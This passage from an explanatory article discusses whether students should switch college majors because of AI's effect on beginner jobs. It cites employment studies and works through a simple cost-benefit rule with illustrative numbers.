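Her reasoning is sensible, but marketing may not be much safer. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), summarizing the Stanford payroll study, writes that employment among young people also fell in marketing and sales, though less than in software development. Their employment held up better in jobs such as nursing, where the work is physical and in person.

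A simple rule shows what a student needs to estimate. If the two fields are otherwise equally attractive, switching pays when:

(risk in old field − risk in new field) × loss if the risk comes true > cost of switching

Suppose a student thinks AI has a 50% chance of closing off beginner jobs in her current field and a 30% chance in the field she might switch to. If being shut out would cost her $100,000 in earnings, the 20-point drop in risk makes switching worth $20,000. She should switch if she is a freshman who would need one extra course for $3,000, but not if she is a senior who would need another year, at a cost of $50,000 in tuition and lost pay.

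Nobody knows the two risks precisely. If the risk were actually 40% in both fields, the freshman's switch would have wasted $3,000, and the senior would have wasted $50,000 had she switched. Weak evidence can justify a cheap change early in a degree but not an expensive one near the end.

Forecasts can also change before students graduate. Burning Glass Institute's *How Changing College Majors Are Reshaping the Future Workforce* compared graduates aged 22 to 24 in 2018 and 2023 and found large increases in technology and health majors, which it linked partly to the rise of AI and data science. Within a few years, AI had instead become a reason to avoid studying technology.

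If many students leave computer science now, fewer graduates will compete for junior programming jobs in 2030, and more will compete for jobs in the fields they chose instead. Health care is a stronger choice than most because an aging population needs more of it regardless of AI, but a student who dislikes caring for patients may not last long in the job.

Adding skills is often easier than changing direction. Faith Maeba, a 21-year-old psychology major at Virginia Commonwealth University, told the Associated Press that she is minoring in AI because she hopes to study behavior in the workplace. She had no coding background and was reluctant when her mother first suggested the minor. If AI matters less in her field than she expects, she will still have her psychology degree.
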